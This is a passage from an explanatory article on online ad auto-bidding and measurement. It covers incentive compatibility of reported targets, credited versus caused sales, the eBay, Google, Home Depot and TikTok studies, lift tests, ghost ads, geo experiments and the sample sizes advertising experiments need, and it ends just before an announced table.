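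*Incentive Mechanism Design for ROI-constrained Auto-bidding* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which an advertiser gains by overstating its target. The advertiser can afford an average of $4 per sale and faces two auctions, each for a certain sale. The highest rival bids are $5 and $1. Suppose the software bids the reported target in each auction. If the advertiser honestly reports $4, it wins one sale for $1. If the advertiser reports $6, it wins both sales for $6 in total, an average of $3 per sale, which is within its real limit.

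They prove that advertisers have no reason to lie about their targets only if two conditions hold. The average cost the software delivers must equal the reported target, and the advertiser's benefit must never fall as the target rises. The first condition resembles the change Google introduced in August and supports Google's case for it, since people learn to enter numbers they don't mean when an optimizer regularly beats its targets. But the model doesn't include budgets, and Google changed only campaigns that were short of budget.

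The second condition fails for the teapot shop. Its profit rises until the target reaches $6 and falls after that, so an owner who could tolerate $10 should still enter $6. Li and colleagues also prove that only a trivial system can satisfy both conditions for advertisers who want profit if the platform doesn't know what a sale is worth to them. The owner of such a shop therefore has to choose a target strategically, whatever the platform does.

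Alimohammadi, Mehta and Perlroth (2024), in *Incentive Compatibility in the Auto-bidding World*, avoid the profit problem by assuming that advertisers want as much value as possible and don't care about cost until it breaks a fixed budget or target. Each advertiser reports its limit to its own optimizer. The optimizers then bid against each other until none can win more value for its advertiser without breaking the reported limit. The researchers call an auction incentive compatible if, in every such stable outcome, no advertiser could have done better by reporting a different limit.

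Even these advertisers can gain by lying. In one example, two advertisers compete for four searches in second-price auctions, and each optimizer uses a single multiplier. The searches are worth the following amounts:

| | Search 1 | Search 2 | Search 3 | Search 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advertiser 1 | 2.1 | 40 | 30 | 20 |
| Advertiser 2 | 1 | 20 | 25 | 100 |

Advertiser 1 has a budget of 20, and Advertiser 2 has 49. If both report their budgets honestly, one stable outcome gives Advertiser 1 the first two searches, worth 42.1, for about 19. If Advertiser 1 reports a budget of only 10, the only stable outcome gives it the first three searches, worth 72.1, for 10.

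This works because each advertiser's bids set the prices its rival pays. In the new outcome, Advertiser 1 bids its full value on every search. Advertiser 2 pays 20 for the fourth search and would have to pay another 30 for the third. The total of 50 would be just over its budget, so it buys only the fourth, which it values most, and bids low on the rest.

Alimohammadi and colleagues prove that first-price auctions, second-price auctions and a broad class of others are not incentive compatible in this sense, for either budgets or targets. First-price auctions are incentive compatible if every optimizer has to use a single multiplier, but using a single multiplier isn't the best way to bid in them, so an advertiser might gain by splitting its campaign.

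These proofs show that profitable lies exist, but they don't show that such lies are common. With two advertisers, the incentive to lie disappears if both value the searches in similar enough proportions, and the researchers think this is often true in practice. In the example, the two advertisers value the fourth search very differently. Advertiser 1 also needs to know its rival's values and budget to find the right lie, and real advertisers rarely have that information.

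The definition is also strict, because it compares the worst outcome of honesty with the best outcome of lying. *Risk-Averse and Optimistic Advertiser Incentive Compatibility in Auto-bidding* (Liaw and Zhu, 2025) instead compares the two worst outcomes with each other, and the two best. By either comparison, an advertiser in a second-price auction gains nothing by reporting a target below its true one. Liaw and Zhu prove this for any number of advertisers if the optimizers can bid freely, and for two advertisers if each optimizer must use a single multiplier.

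Their result covers targets but not budgets, and a cautious advertiser in the four-search example would still lie about its budget. If Advertiser 1 reports its true budget of 20, it might end up with 42.1 or 72.1, since both outcomes are stable. Falsely reporting 10 rules out the worse one.

Incentive compatibility matters less if the market works well when everybody behaves strategically. In *Strategic Budget Selection in a Competitive Autobidding World*, Feng, Lucier and Slivkins (2023) study advertisers with preferences the settings can't express, such as valuing the first hundred sales more than the next hundred. They measure the total the advertisers would be willing to pay for what they win. If advertisers can set budgets and none can gain by changing its settings, that total is at least half the highest possible.

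The guarantee doesn't hold without budgets. If advertisers can set only a maximum bid, which in this model is equivalent to a return target, the loss can grow in proportion to the number of advertisers. Budgets help because they protect an advertiser from unexpectedly high spending. Google's campaigns still have budgets that cap spending, but in the model the optimizer also gets as much value as it can from a limited budget. Google ended that behaviour in August for most campaigns that have a target.

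### If the platform can change the rules

An owner who wants profit would seem better off telling the optimizer to pay up to $12 for each extra sale than giving it an average target, provided the platform keeps its auction rules after it learns what the owner is willing to pay. Under those rules, the $12 limit gives the best result, 120 sales and a $720 profit.

In 2023, Mehta and Perlroth studied a platform that can't commit to its rules. They showed, according to Alimohammadi and colleagues, that an advertiser who wants profit may do better by reporting a target if it fears the platform will change the auction afterwards.

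Suppose the teapot shop offers up to $12 for each sale, and the platform raises its minimum prices to just under that. The shop now pays almost $1,440 for the same 120 sales and keeps almost nothing. If the shop instead sets an average target of $6 per sale, the platform can't collect more than that average however it sets prices, so the shop keeps an average of at least $6 per sale. Such price increases are a realistic concern because Google has raised search ad prices without telling advertisers.

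Google changed the optimizer, announcing the change two months ahead, and said in August that it was leaving the auction alone. But in these models, the optimizer follows a fixed rule that advertisers know when they choose their numbers. An owner who entered $10 as a ceiling in 2024 had no way to ensure it would still be treated as one, because the target field has no option for marking a number as a ceiling.

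## Credited sales and caused sales

Even if Google and the shop's owner agree on what a $10 target means, they are counting different things. The optimizer counts conversions that an attribution rule credits to ads, while the owner wants incremental conversions, the sales that would not have happened without the ads. When a regular customer types the shop's name into Google, clicks the ad at the top and buys a teapot, the optimizer counts a conversion, but the customer would probably have bought the teapot anyway by clicking the shop's free listing just below the ad.

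### How attribution rules assign credit

Last-click attribution gives all the credit for a sale to the last ad the buyer clicked. If somebody discovers the shop through a video ad on Monday and clicks a search ad on Thursday before buying, the search ad gets all the credit.

View-through attribution also credits an ad when someone is shown it, doesn't click, and buys within a set period, often one day. It suits video and social feeds, where an ad can influence people who never click. But it credits the ad even when the buyer scrolled past without noticing it.

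Modeled attribution uses software to estimate how much credit each ad deserves. *Amazon Ads Multi-Touch Attribution* (Lewis, Zettelmeyer and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways to split the credit. The simplest gives every ad an equal share. Others give more to ads closer to the purchase, and newer ones learn the shares from customer records.

All of these methods divide the credit for a sale among ads, so the ads together get full credit even if none of them made a difference. More sophisticated models don't necessarily fix this. Lewis and colleagues cite a 2023 study of almost 2,000 Meta campaigns in which advanced models without experimental data misjudged the effect of ads by 488 to 948 percent.

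### Why optimization widens the gap

Suppose a shop sells tea sets and can advertise to either of two groups. The attribution rule credits the ad with every purchase by someone it reached.

| | Regular customers | People new to the shop |
|---|---|---|
| People reached | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Cost of the ads | $500 | $500 |
| Purchases without the ad | 200 (20%) | 10 (1%) |
| Purchases with the ad | 210 (21%) | 30 (3%) |
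| Reported cost per sale | $2.38 | $16.67 |
| Cost per caused sale | $50 | $25 |

An optimizer set to maximize conversions shows ads to the regular customers, because each credited sale to them costs a seventh as much as one to new people. But each sale the ads actually cause costs twice as much among regular customers. If each tea set is worth $30 to the shop before advertising costs, the ads to regular customers lose $200 and the ads to new people earn $100.

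An advertiser who split $1,000 evenly between the groups would get 240 credited sales, of which the ads caused 30. If the optimizer then finds another 1,000 regular customers like the first and moves all the money to regular customers, credited sales rise to 420 and caused sales fall to 20. The advertiser sees the cost per credited sale drop from $4.17 to $2.38, while the cost per caused sale rises from $33 to $50.

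The optimizer correctly predicted who was going to buy, and a more accurate model would have moved the money sooner.

Search ads have the same problem. In the earlier example of three auctions, a past visitor's click cost $1.00 and had a 10 percent chance of leading to a $60 sale, so it was the best buy. Suppose that visitor had an 8 percent chance of buying without the ad. The click adds only $1.20 of expected sales. The stranger searching for "cast iron teapot" had a 5 percent chance of buying. If that chance would have been 1 percent without the ad, the click adds $2.40 of expected sales for 75 cents, so a shop with one dollar to spend should buy the stranger's click.

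These examples assume that likely buyers are hard to influence. If they were instead the easiest people to persuade, the optimizer would target the right group, even though it selected them for being likely to buy. An advertiser needs an experiment to find out which is the case.

Discounting the reported total doesn't solve the problem either. In an example from Lewis and colleagues, an experiment measures 900 caused sales where the attribution rule credited 1,000, so the advertiser multiplies later reports by 0.9. For the tea-set seller, an experiment covering both groups would measure 30 caused sales out of 240 credited, a factor of 0.125. If the seller applies that factor to both groups, regular customers still look seven times cheaper than new people. To change the optimizer's choice, the seller needs a separate factor for each group, about 0.05 for regular customers and 0.67 for new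 people.

### The eBay experiments

In 2012 eBay was bidding on more than 100 million keywords and keyword combinations, and its ads were very profitable by the usual measures. *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness* (Blake, Nosko and Tadelis, 2014) reports what happened when the company switched many of those ads off. All three economists worked at eBay's research lab.

The researchers started with brand keywords, which covered any search containing the word "eBay", such as "ebay shoes". In March 2012, eBay stopped buying ads on these searches on Yahoo and Microsoft's search engine, but kept buying them on Google for comparison. Clicks from Microsoft's site fell by 5.6 percent. After adjusting for the season, they put the loss at about half a percent of all clicks, or roughly 1.5 percent of the clicks eBay had been paying for, because nearly all the people who would have clicked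 an ad used the free listing instead.

Two more tests of brand ads had similar results. When eBay paused brand ads on Google that July, its traffic from Google fell by 3 percent, though this test had no comparison group. In January 2013 eBay stopped brand ads in eight of Germany's 16 states, chosen at random, and found no measurable effect on sales. With so few regions, that test could easily have missed a small effect.

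The main experiment covered searches that did not mention eBay, from "cell phone" to "used gibson les paul". The researchers used the 210 market areas into which the ratings company Nielsen divides the United States. They drew a random set of candidates, then used an algorithm to pick test and comparison areas whose past sales had moved together. For 60 days, eBay bought no non-brand search ads in 68 areas and kept buying them in the other 142.

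Sales credited to Google ads, meaning purchases within 24 hours of an ad click, fell by more than 72 percent in the 68 areas. (Some remained because the researchers and Google sometimes placed the same buyer in different areas.) But total sales hardly changed. The researchers estimated that the ads had been adding 0.66 percent to sales, too little to distinguish from zero.

Most of the visitors lost from ads reached the site another way. For every 1 percent drop in visits from ads, visits from free search results rose by 0.5 percent and visits from people going straight to the site rose by 0.23 percent.

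The average combines customers who responded differently to the ads. The ads brought in new registered users and increased purchases by people who had bought only once or twice in the previous year, but had no significant effect on people who had bought more often. They also worked on people who hadn't bought anything for more than a year, but not on those who had bought within the last two months. Product type made no consistent difference across the 378 categories the researchers checked.

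Frequent buyers generated most of eBay's ad clicks and credited sales. Blake and colleagues trace this to how search ads are priced. A print ad costs the same whoever responds to it, but an advertiser pays for each click on a search ad, including clicks from loyal customers looking for the quickest route to the site.

The researchers estimated eBay's return on search ads at minus 63 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from minus 124 to minus 3 percent. At that estimate, a dollar of advertising brought back about 37 cents of revenue. A simple regression of sales on ad spending, the kind of analysis many firms used, gave a return of more than 4,000 percent. With controls for date and region, the return was still above 1,600 percent.

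The return was clearly negative even though the effect on sales was indistinguishable from zero. The ads cost about 1.8 percent of eBay's revenue, so they had to raise sales by about that much to pay for themselves, and the experiment just about ruled out an increase that large.

The return is less certain than the sales result, because eBay kept its real figures confidential and the researchers had to use public ones. Their $51 million estimate of yearly ad spending came from a 2010 press report. They also measured only short-term sales, which leaves out what new customers brought in by the ads might buy in later years. Counting those purchases would raise the return, but not for ads clicked by people who already shop on eBay every week.

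### Google's studies and the Home Depot test

In 2011, Google's statisticians had reached a figure much more favorable to search ads. Chan, Yuan and colleagues concluded in *Incremental Clicks Impact Of Search Advertising* that 89 percent of clicks on search ads were incremental, meaning the visits would not have happened without the ads. Lysen (2013), in *Incremental Clicks Impact of Mobile Search Advertising*, found that the figure was 88 percent for ads on mobile phones, across 327 advertisers.

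In a simple example of the 2011 method, an advertiser gets 400 free clicks and 300 ad clicks a month. When it stops advertising, free clicks rise to 500. Free listings have replaced 100 of the 300 lost ad clicks, so the other 200, or two-thirds, were incremental. Google used software to find advertisers whose daily spending had suddenly dropped by more than 95 percent, and a statistical model to estimate how many clicks each would have received if it had kept spending. About 55 percent of the studies passed Google's quality checks, and the average came from 446 of them.

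These advertisers were not randomly assigned to pause their ads, and an advertiser may pause just when its business is changing for other reasons. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that a randomized experiment would be more rigorous.

The bigger difference from the eBay study is that Google counted clicks rather than sales. eBay's non-brand ads also did quite well by that measure. When they were turned off, the total number of clicks fell by about 58 percent of the number of ad clicks lost. Sales barely fell, partly because one shopper may click through from Google to eBay several times before buying. Google's method also ignored people who reached a site without searching, so a customer who missed the ad and typed in eBay's address would count as lost.

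The same assumption affects Google's advice on whether to keep advertising. Chan and colleagues recommend search ads if

(v − c)/v > r × (1 − incremental share),

where v is the value of an ad click, c is its cost, and r is the value of a free click relative to an ad click. Suppose an ad click is worth $1.00 and costs 60 cents, and free clicks are worth the same as ad clicks. The left side is 0.4. With an incremental share of 89 percent, the right side is 0.11, so the ads look like a bargain. But this treats every click that doesn't come back through a free listing as a lost $1.00. If most of those customers buy anyway, as eBay's did, the ads lose money.

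The advertisers in Google's sample were also less able to rely on free listings. Chan and Van Alstine (2012), in *Impact of Organic Ranking on Ad Click Incrementality*, found that 66 percent of ad clicks came from searches where the advertiser had no free listing on the first page. Where it did have one, the incremental share depended on its position:

| Advertiser's free listing | Incremental share of ad clicks |
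|---|---|
| First | 50% |
| Second to fourth | 82% |
| Fifth or lower | 96% |

A company usually ranks high in searches for its own name. Search Engine Land's *Even With A #1 Organic Ranking, Paid Ads Provide 50% Incremental Clicks* reports Chan's view that organic ranking can sometimes indicate whether a search is for a brand or something generic. That fits eBay's results, although eBay kept far more than half of its brand clicks without the ads. An unknown teapot shop has more to lose from switching off its ads, because people searching for "teapot" may not find it otherwise.

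Home Depot, the American home-improvement chain, ran its own shut-off test in November 2020. Its head of paid search, Mr Booth, described it to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2023) in the government's antitrust case against Google. For about 15 days, the company stopped its text and shopping ads on Google and Bing in selected regions and kept them running elsewhere. Booth said revenue in the selected regions fell by a meaningful amount. Some of the lost ad traffic returned through free listings, and Booth thought most of the rest had gone to competitors. Home Depot then switched the ads back on.

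This result may be compatible with eBay's, though it looks like the opposite. The size of Home Depot's revenue loss isn't public, and even a fall of 1 or 2 percent would matter to such a large company. The test compared revenue with and without ads, so it supports Booth's claim that the ads caused sales, but outsiders can't tell whether those sales covered the cost of the ads. If the ads did work better for Home Depot, one likely reason is that people seldom buy refrigerators and can get the same model from Lowe's, a rival chain. Those shoppers would then resemble eBay's infrequent buyers more than its regulars.

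Home Depot reallocates its search budget every day based on credited return on ad spend. Booth told the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia that this return roughly doubled on Bing after the company adopted auction-time bidding there. Because the figure counts credited sales, it could rise whether the optimizer won new customers or got better at finding people who were already going to buy from Home Depot.

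The shut-off test required staff from several departments and an outside consultancy. The U.S. Department of Justice (2024) argued in a filing that many advertisers can't afford to measure returns correctly, though it had an interest in showing that advertisers can't easily compare their options. Google's expert conceded in the same case that businesses don't know exactly what would have happened without an ad.

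### Cannibalized and diverted sales

Marketers call a credited sale cannibalized if the customer would have arrived without the ad. *Attributed, But Not Incremental* (Li, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), a paper from TikTok, measures how common this is among the ads the company buys to attract new users to its app. Across two markets, with two advertising channels in each, attribution overstated the number of new users the ads brought in by 179 to 334 percent. So 64 to 77 percent of the credited users would have joined anyway.

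TikTok couldn't run experiments everywhere all the time, so it used past experiments to correct its daily reports. A model trained on those experiments estimated how many new users the ads caused each day, based on the calendar, the state of each campaign and signs of how fast the app was growing without ads. The system then divided the correction among individual campaigns. Across 18 rounds of later experiments, the corrected figures had 91 percent less error than the raw ones.

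TikTok's teams used the corrected figures to move their budgets, and the cannibalized share fell by about 15 percentage points. The drop is an improvement in what the advertiser cares about, but no comparison group kept using the old reports, so other changes in the market could account for some of it. The campaign figures are also less reliable than the channel totals, because the system estimated how to divide the correction among campaigns instead of testing each one.

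Attribution can also miss sales that ads did cause. Konitzer (2026), in *Media Measurement and the Assisted Own Goal*, considers people who discover a product on a social network but buy it from a large marketplace they trust more. If an ad persuades 1,000 people, 300 of them buy on the marketplace, and the marketplace shares no data, the advertiser sees 700 sales. In general, the reported return is the true return multiplied by

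1 − τ(1 − φ),

where τ is the share of buyers who go elsewhere and φ is the share of their purchases that the advertiser can still trace to the ad.

A moderate undercount of sales can greatly affect budgets. Advertisers commonly keep spending on a channel until the reported return on the next dollar falls to some minimum. Suppose sales grow with the square root of spending, so that four times the money buys twice the sales. An advertiser that sees only 70 percent of its sales will spend 49 percent of the right amount.

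Konitzer goes further and argues that a better ad could reduce the social network's revenue if the extra people it persuaded were especially likely to buy elsewhere and the marketplace's own ads then got the credit. The paper's model is theoretical and doesn't measure how often this happens. Konitzer works for GrowthLoop, whose software runs the kind of experiment the paper recommends. But some advertisers already allow for the problem. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, they accept a lower reported return from ads that reach people early, because those ads send customers to channels with higher reported returns.

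TikTok's problem makes reported results too high and Konitzer's makes them too low, but both shift money toward ads that reach people just before they buy, which get too much credit, and away from ads that first interest them in the product, which get too little.

### Bids on the shop's own name

People who search for an advertiser's own name are likely to buy, and Booth testified that clicks on Home Depot's name cost a fraction of what other clicks cost. A Performance Max campaign can therefore lower its average cost by advertising on these searches.

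Suppose a campaign with a $10 target CPA is credited with 100 sales for $1,000. Forty came from searches for the shop's name and cost $1 each. The other 60 cost $16 each. If each sale is worth $12 to the shop before advertising costs, the campaign appears to have made a $200 profit. But if the 40 customers who searched for the shop would have bought anyway, the shop spent $1,000 to get 60 sales worth $720, a loss of $280.

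The usual fix is a brand exclusion, a setting that keeps the campaign off searches for names the advertiser lists. In this example it saves only $40 directly. The larger benefit is that the $1 sales no longer offset the $16 ones in the average cost per sale. If the target stays the same, the optimizer has to stop buying its most expensive clicks, and reported sales fall sharply. An owner who judges the campaign by that number may conclude that the exclusion failed and turn it off.

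Some advertisers buy their own name to keep rivals from taking the top spot. Blake and colleagues compare this to a prisoner's dilemma. Both companies would be better off if neither bid on the other's name, but each is tempted to, and the search engine collects the money. When eBay stopped buying its name, it didn't see competitors take its place, although some retailers kept bidding on phrases such as "ebay shoes".

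The eBay tests are good evidence for excluding brand searches for a famous company with the top free listing. They are weaker evidence for a small shop with a generic name and an aggressive competitor. Google found that half of ad clicks are incremental even with the top free listing, so such a shop should probably test a temporary pause before excluding brand searches permanently.

### Ads to existing customers

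Advertisers also try to stop the optimizer from spending on people who already buy from them. They can exclude a list of past customers or use a new-customer goal. This goal makes the optimizer bid more for first-time buyers or bid only for them. If the tea-set seller's optimizer bid only for first-time buyers, it would pay $25 per caused sale instead of $50.

eBay's results support the idea, since its ads worked on new users and had no significant effect on frequent buyers. They also suggest that a strict new-customers-only setting goes too far, because the ads won back people who hadn't bought for a year. A shop could treat those people as new by leaving them off its customer list. But eBay learned this by switching ads off, so its experiment doesn't test how well a platform's new-customer setting works.

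A new-customer goal removes one large group of people who would have bought anyway, but the optimizer can still target others among first-time buyers. Every conversion in the TikTok study was a new user, and most of the credited ones in the reported markets would have joined without the ad. Similarly, someone who hears about a teapot shop from a friend and searches for it that evening is a new customer, but may not need an ad to buy.

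### Junk leads

Dentists, builders and insurers usually can't complete a sale on their websites, so they count a submitted form as a conversion. The optimizer then directs spending toward forms that cost little to obtain. Some come from bots, some from people who tapped the wrong button, and some from people who want a free quote and will never buy.

Suppose a dentist spends $500 on ads in mobile games and $500 on search ads. The game ads produce 100 forms and two patients. The search ads produce 20 forms and five patients. The optimizer compares the cost per form, $5 for the game ads and $25 for the search ads, and moves the budget to the games, where a patient costs $250 instead of $100.

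To correct this, the dentist can report completed sales to the platform. The website saves an identifier for the ad click with each form. When someone becomes a patient, the dentist uploads that identifier, with the value of the treatment if possible, and sets the optimizer to bid for patients instead of forms. Home Depot does something similar when it counts purchases in its stores as well as online. Booth agreed that sharing this data with Google was important for improving campaigns, but gave no measurement of how much it helped.

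In the dentist's case, the new signal would reverse the optimizer's ranking of the two sources. But patients are much scarcer than forms and may take weeks to appear. At $100 per patient, the 30 conversions Google recommends for judging a campaign would cost $3,000, compared with $750 for 30 forms from search ads. The dentist could instead upload booked appointments, which are more common and arrive sooner, but the optimizer might then find people who book and don't turn up. Even a perfect record of patients would include some who had already chosen this dentist and clicked the ad to find the phone number.

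## Measuring caused sales by experiment

The owner of the teapot shop can't see the optimizer's predictions, and the conversions it reports may include sales the ads didn't cause. But the owner can check its work by having the platform withhold the ads from a random group of people. If that group buys as many teapots per person as everyone else, the ads caused no extra sales. This randomized experiment, called a lift test, measures the combined effect of everything the optimizer did, from the people it picked to the prices it paid. The owner can learn whether those choices worked without understanding them, though a bad result won't show which ones went wrong.

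### A lift test on Facebook

Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022), in *Close Enough?*, describe how Facebook runs its test, called Conversion Lift:

1. Facebook randomly assigns everyone in the advertiser's target audience to a test group or a control group. The advertiser chooses the split.
2. When someone in either group opens the app, the ad enters the auction as usual. If it wins and the person is in the test group, Facebook can show it.
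3. If it wins and the person is in the control group, Facebook shows the runner-up, which is the ad this person would have seen if the campaign didn't exist.
4. Code on the advertiser's website reports purchases by people in both groups, whether or not they clicked anything.
5. Facebook compares the two purchase rates, counting only people for whom the ad entered at least one auction.

Suppose a retailer tests a campaign on a million people and puts 900,000 in the test group. That group makes 9,900 purchases, a rate of 1.1 percent. The control group of 100,000 makes 1,000 purchases, or 1.0 percent. At that rate, the test group would have made about 9,000 purchases without the ads, so the ads caused about 900. If the ads cost $27,000, each caused sale cost $30. An attribution rule might have credited the same ads with 3,000 sales at $9 each.

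Some people in the test group never see the ad, because they don't open the app or a rival outbids the retailer. If 675,000 of the 900,000 saw it, they made all 900 extra purchases, and the effect per person reached is 0.13 percentage points, compared with 0.1 across the whole group.

Facebook, not the retailer, bears the cost of the control group. That cost is the difference between what Facebook would charge for the winning ad and for the runner-up, which is small because so many advertisers compete. But the retailer has to trust Facebook to assign people to the groups and count purchases correctly, and in 2020 Facebook disclosed that a bug had distorted the figures it gave advertisers for about a year.

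Facebook can run this test because it controls the auction and because people log in to the same account on their phones and laptops. Chalasani, Buchalter and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual-based Incrementality Measurement in a Digital Ad-Buying Platform*, describe the difficulties their company, MediaMath, faced without either advantage. MediaMath bought ads for clients in other companies' auctions and recognized people by browser cookies and phone identifiers. If the software assigns each of a person's two devices by a coin flip, there is a 50 percent chance that one lands in the test group and the other in the control group. That person may then see the ad on a laptop in the test group and buy on a phone in the control group, so the test understates the ad's effect.

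MediaMath's clients usually found no lift, or even negative lift, in their tests. Chalasani and colleagues blame faulty measurement, partly because companies spend billions of dollars on ads. Mixed-up test and control groups could well hide a real effect, but heavy spending is weak evidence that there is one. eBay, for example, spent heavily on search ads and found in its own experiment that they did almost nothing.

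### Ghost ads

Facebook's method compares everyone in the two groups, including people the ad never reached. In the median Facebook experiment, 77 percent of the test group saw the ad, so the others add little noise. On a network of websites, the share who see the ad can be 3 percent or less. At 3 percent, a test that compares whole groups needs about 33 times as many people as one that compares only those the ad reached with their counterparts in the control group.

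It's hard to identify those counterparts, because nobody in the control group saw the ad. Advertisers used to solve this by buying charity ads for the control group and comparing people who saw the charity ad with people who saw the real one. *Ghost Ads* (Johnson, Lewis and Nubbemeyer, 2016) explains why automated delivery ruined this method. In the paper's example, the shoe brand Christian Louboutin runs a campaign, and the control group gets ads for a sea turtle rescue charity. The optimizer learns who clicks on each ad, so it shows the shoe ad to women who visit fashion sites and the turtle ad to men who visit nature sites. These two audiences would buy different numbers of shoes even if the ads had no effect.

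With ghost ads, the platform shows the control group whatever would fill the slot if Louboutin stopped advertising. It also simulates the auction with the Louboutin ad included, and if that ad wins, the platform records a "ghost ad" in its database. It can then compare people who saw at least one Louboutin ad with people who had at least one ghost ad. Some of the control group will see a competitor's shoes, so the test also measures sales that Louboutin's ads keep from going to rivals.

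The match holds only for the first ad each person sees. If that ad brings somebody to Louboutin's website, the optimizer may show them many more. It can't do the same for their counterpart in the control group, who never saw an ad and never visited. The comparison between the groups is still fair, but an advertiser can't learn whether ten ads work better than three by comparing people who saw ten real ads with people who had ten ghost ads, and doing the same for three.

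Google needed a further step for its display network because a website can reject an ad after Google has chosen it, and Google can't know which ghost ads a website would have rejected. It therefore runs the simulated auction for both groups before the real one and marks everyone for whom the ad wins. The test compares the marked people in the two groups, then adjusts for the few in the treatment group who never saw the ad.

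Johnson and colleagues tried this with an online sports retailer that advertised to people who had already looked at products on its site. The ads raised transactions by 12 percent. People who have just viewed a product are likely buyers, so the result shows that an optimizer doesn't always waste money by favoring likely buyers. In the simulation, Google missed only 3.2 percent of the people who saw the ads, and those people had seen few of the ads.

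Only a company that can rerun the auction and record the result can use ghost ads, and MediaMath could do neither. If it had waited until it won an auction to assign people to groups, its clients would have paid for slots they left empty. So it assigned people before bidding and had to correct for the auctions it lost.

### Holding out whole regions

An advertiser can avoid relying on the platform's sorting by switching off its ads in some regions, as eBay and Home Depot did. Lewis, Rao and Reiley (2015) note in *Measuring the Effects of Advertising* that when bidders lose an auction, they can't track what people do afterward, so they can experiment only by varying where and when they advertise.

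The advertiser divides the country into areas large enough that few people live in one and shop in another. It pairs areas whose sales have moved together in the past and stops advertising in one area of each pair, chosen at random. After a few weeks, it compares how much sales have changed in the two sets of areas.

Suppose the areas that lose their ads normally sell $100,000 a month, and the others sell $200,000. During the test, sales in the areas with ads rise by 10 percent to $220,000. The areas without ads should have reached $110,000, but they reach only $104,500. The $5,500 shortfall is the estimate of the sales the ads would have added. If half of each sale is gross profit and the ads would have cost $3,000, they would have brought in $2,750 in gross profit, $250 less than their cost.

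The advertiser needs only working location targeting from the platform, and location is one of the few hard limits that Advantage+ keeps. The advertiser can take the sales figures from its own books and include purchases in physical stores or on a marketplace, as long as it knows where the buyers live.

However, much more than ads affects regional sales. A storm or a new competitor changes sales across a whole area, and having more customers per area won't average that out. If sales in the two sets of areas often diverge by 4 percent in a month when the ads stay the same, the 5 percent shortfall in this example could easily be due to chance. The advertiser can measure this normal variation in advance by running the same comparison on past months when the ads didn't change.

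### Why a lift test needs so many people

Online ads cost so little per person that they can pay for themselves with a tiny effect on sales, which is hard to detect among people's ordinary purchases. In *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, Lewis and Rao (2013) analyzed 25 experiments that large American retailers and financial firms ran with Yahoo. The ads cost $2.8 million in total.

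In a typical campaign, based on median figures from the 19 retail experiments, the ads cost 14 cents per customer over two weeks. The average customer spends $7 in that time, but the standard deviation is $75 because most people buy nothing and a few spend a lot. If half of each sale is gross profit, ads that raise sales by 35 cents per person bring in 17.5 cents of profit for every 14 cents spent. Most companies would be glad to have that 25 percent return.

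The number of people needed in each group to detect those 35 cents is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (75 / 0.35)² ≈ 720,000.

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5 percent if the ads do nothing, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect if it is real. The last term squares the ratio of noise to effect, so detecting an effect half as large requires four times as many people. Lewis and Rao calculate that a test with 200,000 people in total would fail to detect this successful campaign's effect 74 percent of the time.

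Advertising to 720,000 people at 14 cents each costs about $101,000. By not advertising to a control group of the same size, the advertiser gives up about $25,000 in profit if the ads work and saves about $101,000 if they don't. Advertisers who worry about lost sales keep the control group small, and in the median Facebook experiment it was 10 percent of the total. But a 90–10 split needs 2.8 times as many people as an even split to measure the effect with the same precision, or 4 million instead of 1.44 million in this example.

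Even this test can only distinguish a good campaign from a useless one. A campaign that breaks even adds 28 cents per person, 7 cents less than one that returns 25 percent. Detecting that difference takes 25 times as many people, or 18 million in each group.

Only 10 of the 25 experiments were large enough to reliably distinguish a campaign that broke even from one that did nothing. Three could distinguish a 50 percent return from zero, and none could distinguish a 10 percent return from zero. The median retail experiment would have needed 61 times as many people to distinguish a 10 percent return from zero. *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (Lewis and Rao, 2015), the published version of the study, reports that the median confidence interval for the return was more than 100 percentage points wide.

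An average of many campaigns is easier to measure, but an advertiser also wants to know where to stop spending. That requires comparing several levels of spending, and Lewis and Rao consider it practically impossible to trace the full curve of caused sales against spending. The shop owner found a marginal cost earlier by comparing a $6 target with a $7 target. That cost is much harder to find if the owner counts only the sales that the ads caused.

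Lewis and Rao warn that their results may not apply to small firms or new products, and a new shop can be much easier to test. Suppose one in 1,000 people would buy a teapot without the ads, each sale is worth $12 to the shop, and the ads again cost 14 cents per person. The ads break even if they produce one extra sale for every 86 people. With two groups of 800, break-even ads would lead to about ten sales in the group that sees them and one in the group that doesn't, which is enough for an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect. The test would require $112 of advertising, if a platform would run one that small.

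Platforms have begun to allow smaller tests. In 2025 Google lowered the minimum budget for its incrementality tests to $5,000. For the typical retailer in the Yahoo data, $5,000 buys ads for about 36,000 people. With an equally large control group, such a test could reliably detect only effects of at least about $1.57 per person, which is 4.5 times the effect of the successful campaign. The lower minimum lets more advertisers run tests, but a large retailer learns very little if a $5,000 test finds no effect.

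### How common experiments are

Published studies report how many experiments they analyzed, but not what share of advertisers run them. Johnson, Lewis and Nubbemeyer (2017), in *The Online Display Ad Effectiveness Funnel & Carryover*, analyzed 432 experiments by 431 advertisers on Google's display network. The median campaign raised site visits by 17 percent and conversions by 8 percent. *Close Enough?* used 563 large experiments that American advertisers started on Facebook over four months. These were a sample of a larger total, because the researchers had limited computing power. Even ten times as many would be few compared with the more than one million advertisers on Performance Max.

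Many advertisers see the control group as a loss. Gordon and colleagues report that marketing staff may face pressure inside their company to reach as many people as possible. Johnson and colleagues mention an advertiser that wanted to put less than 2 percent of people in the control group.

### Trying to do without a control group

When a campaign has no control group, analysts need another way to estimate caused sales. Gordon and colleagues tested two methods on Facebook's experiments from 2019 and 2020, which contained 663 pairs of test and control groups. The median experiment covered 7.3 million people. They set aside each control group and tried to reproduce the experiment's result from the test group alone, by comparing people who saw the ad with people who didn't.

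Those people differ in ways that affect sales. People who see more ads spend more time online, so they have more chances to buy things there, and Facebook also chooses to show ads to people it expects to convert. The researchers tried to correct for this with more than 5,000 facts about each person, including their interests, past purchases from the advertiser and Facebook's estimate of how likely they were to convert.

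One method, propensity score matching, estimates each person's chance of seeing the ad. It sorts people into 100 bands by that estimate and, within each band, compares those who saw the ad with those who didn't. The other, double machine learning, also predicts who will convert, and combines the two predictions to reduce the effect of errors in either.

The table shows the median lift, which is the percentage increase in conversions among people who saw the ad.

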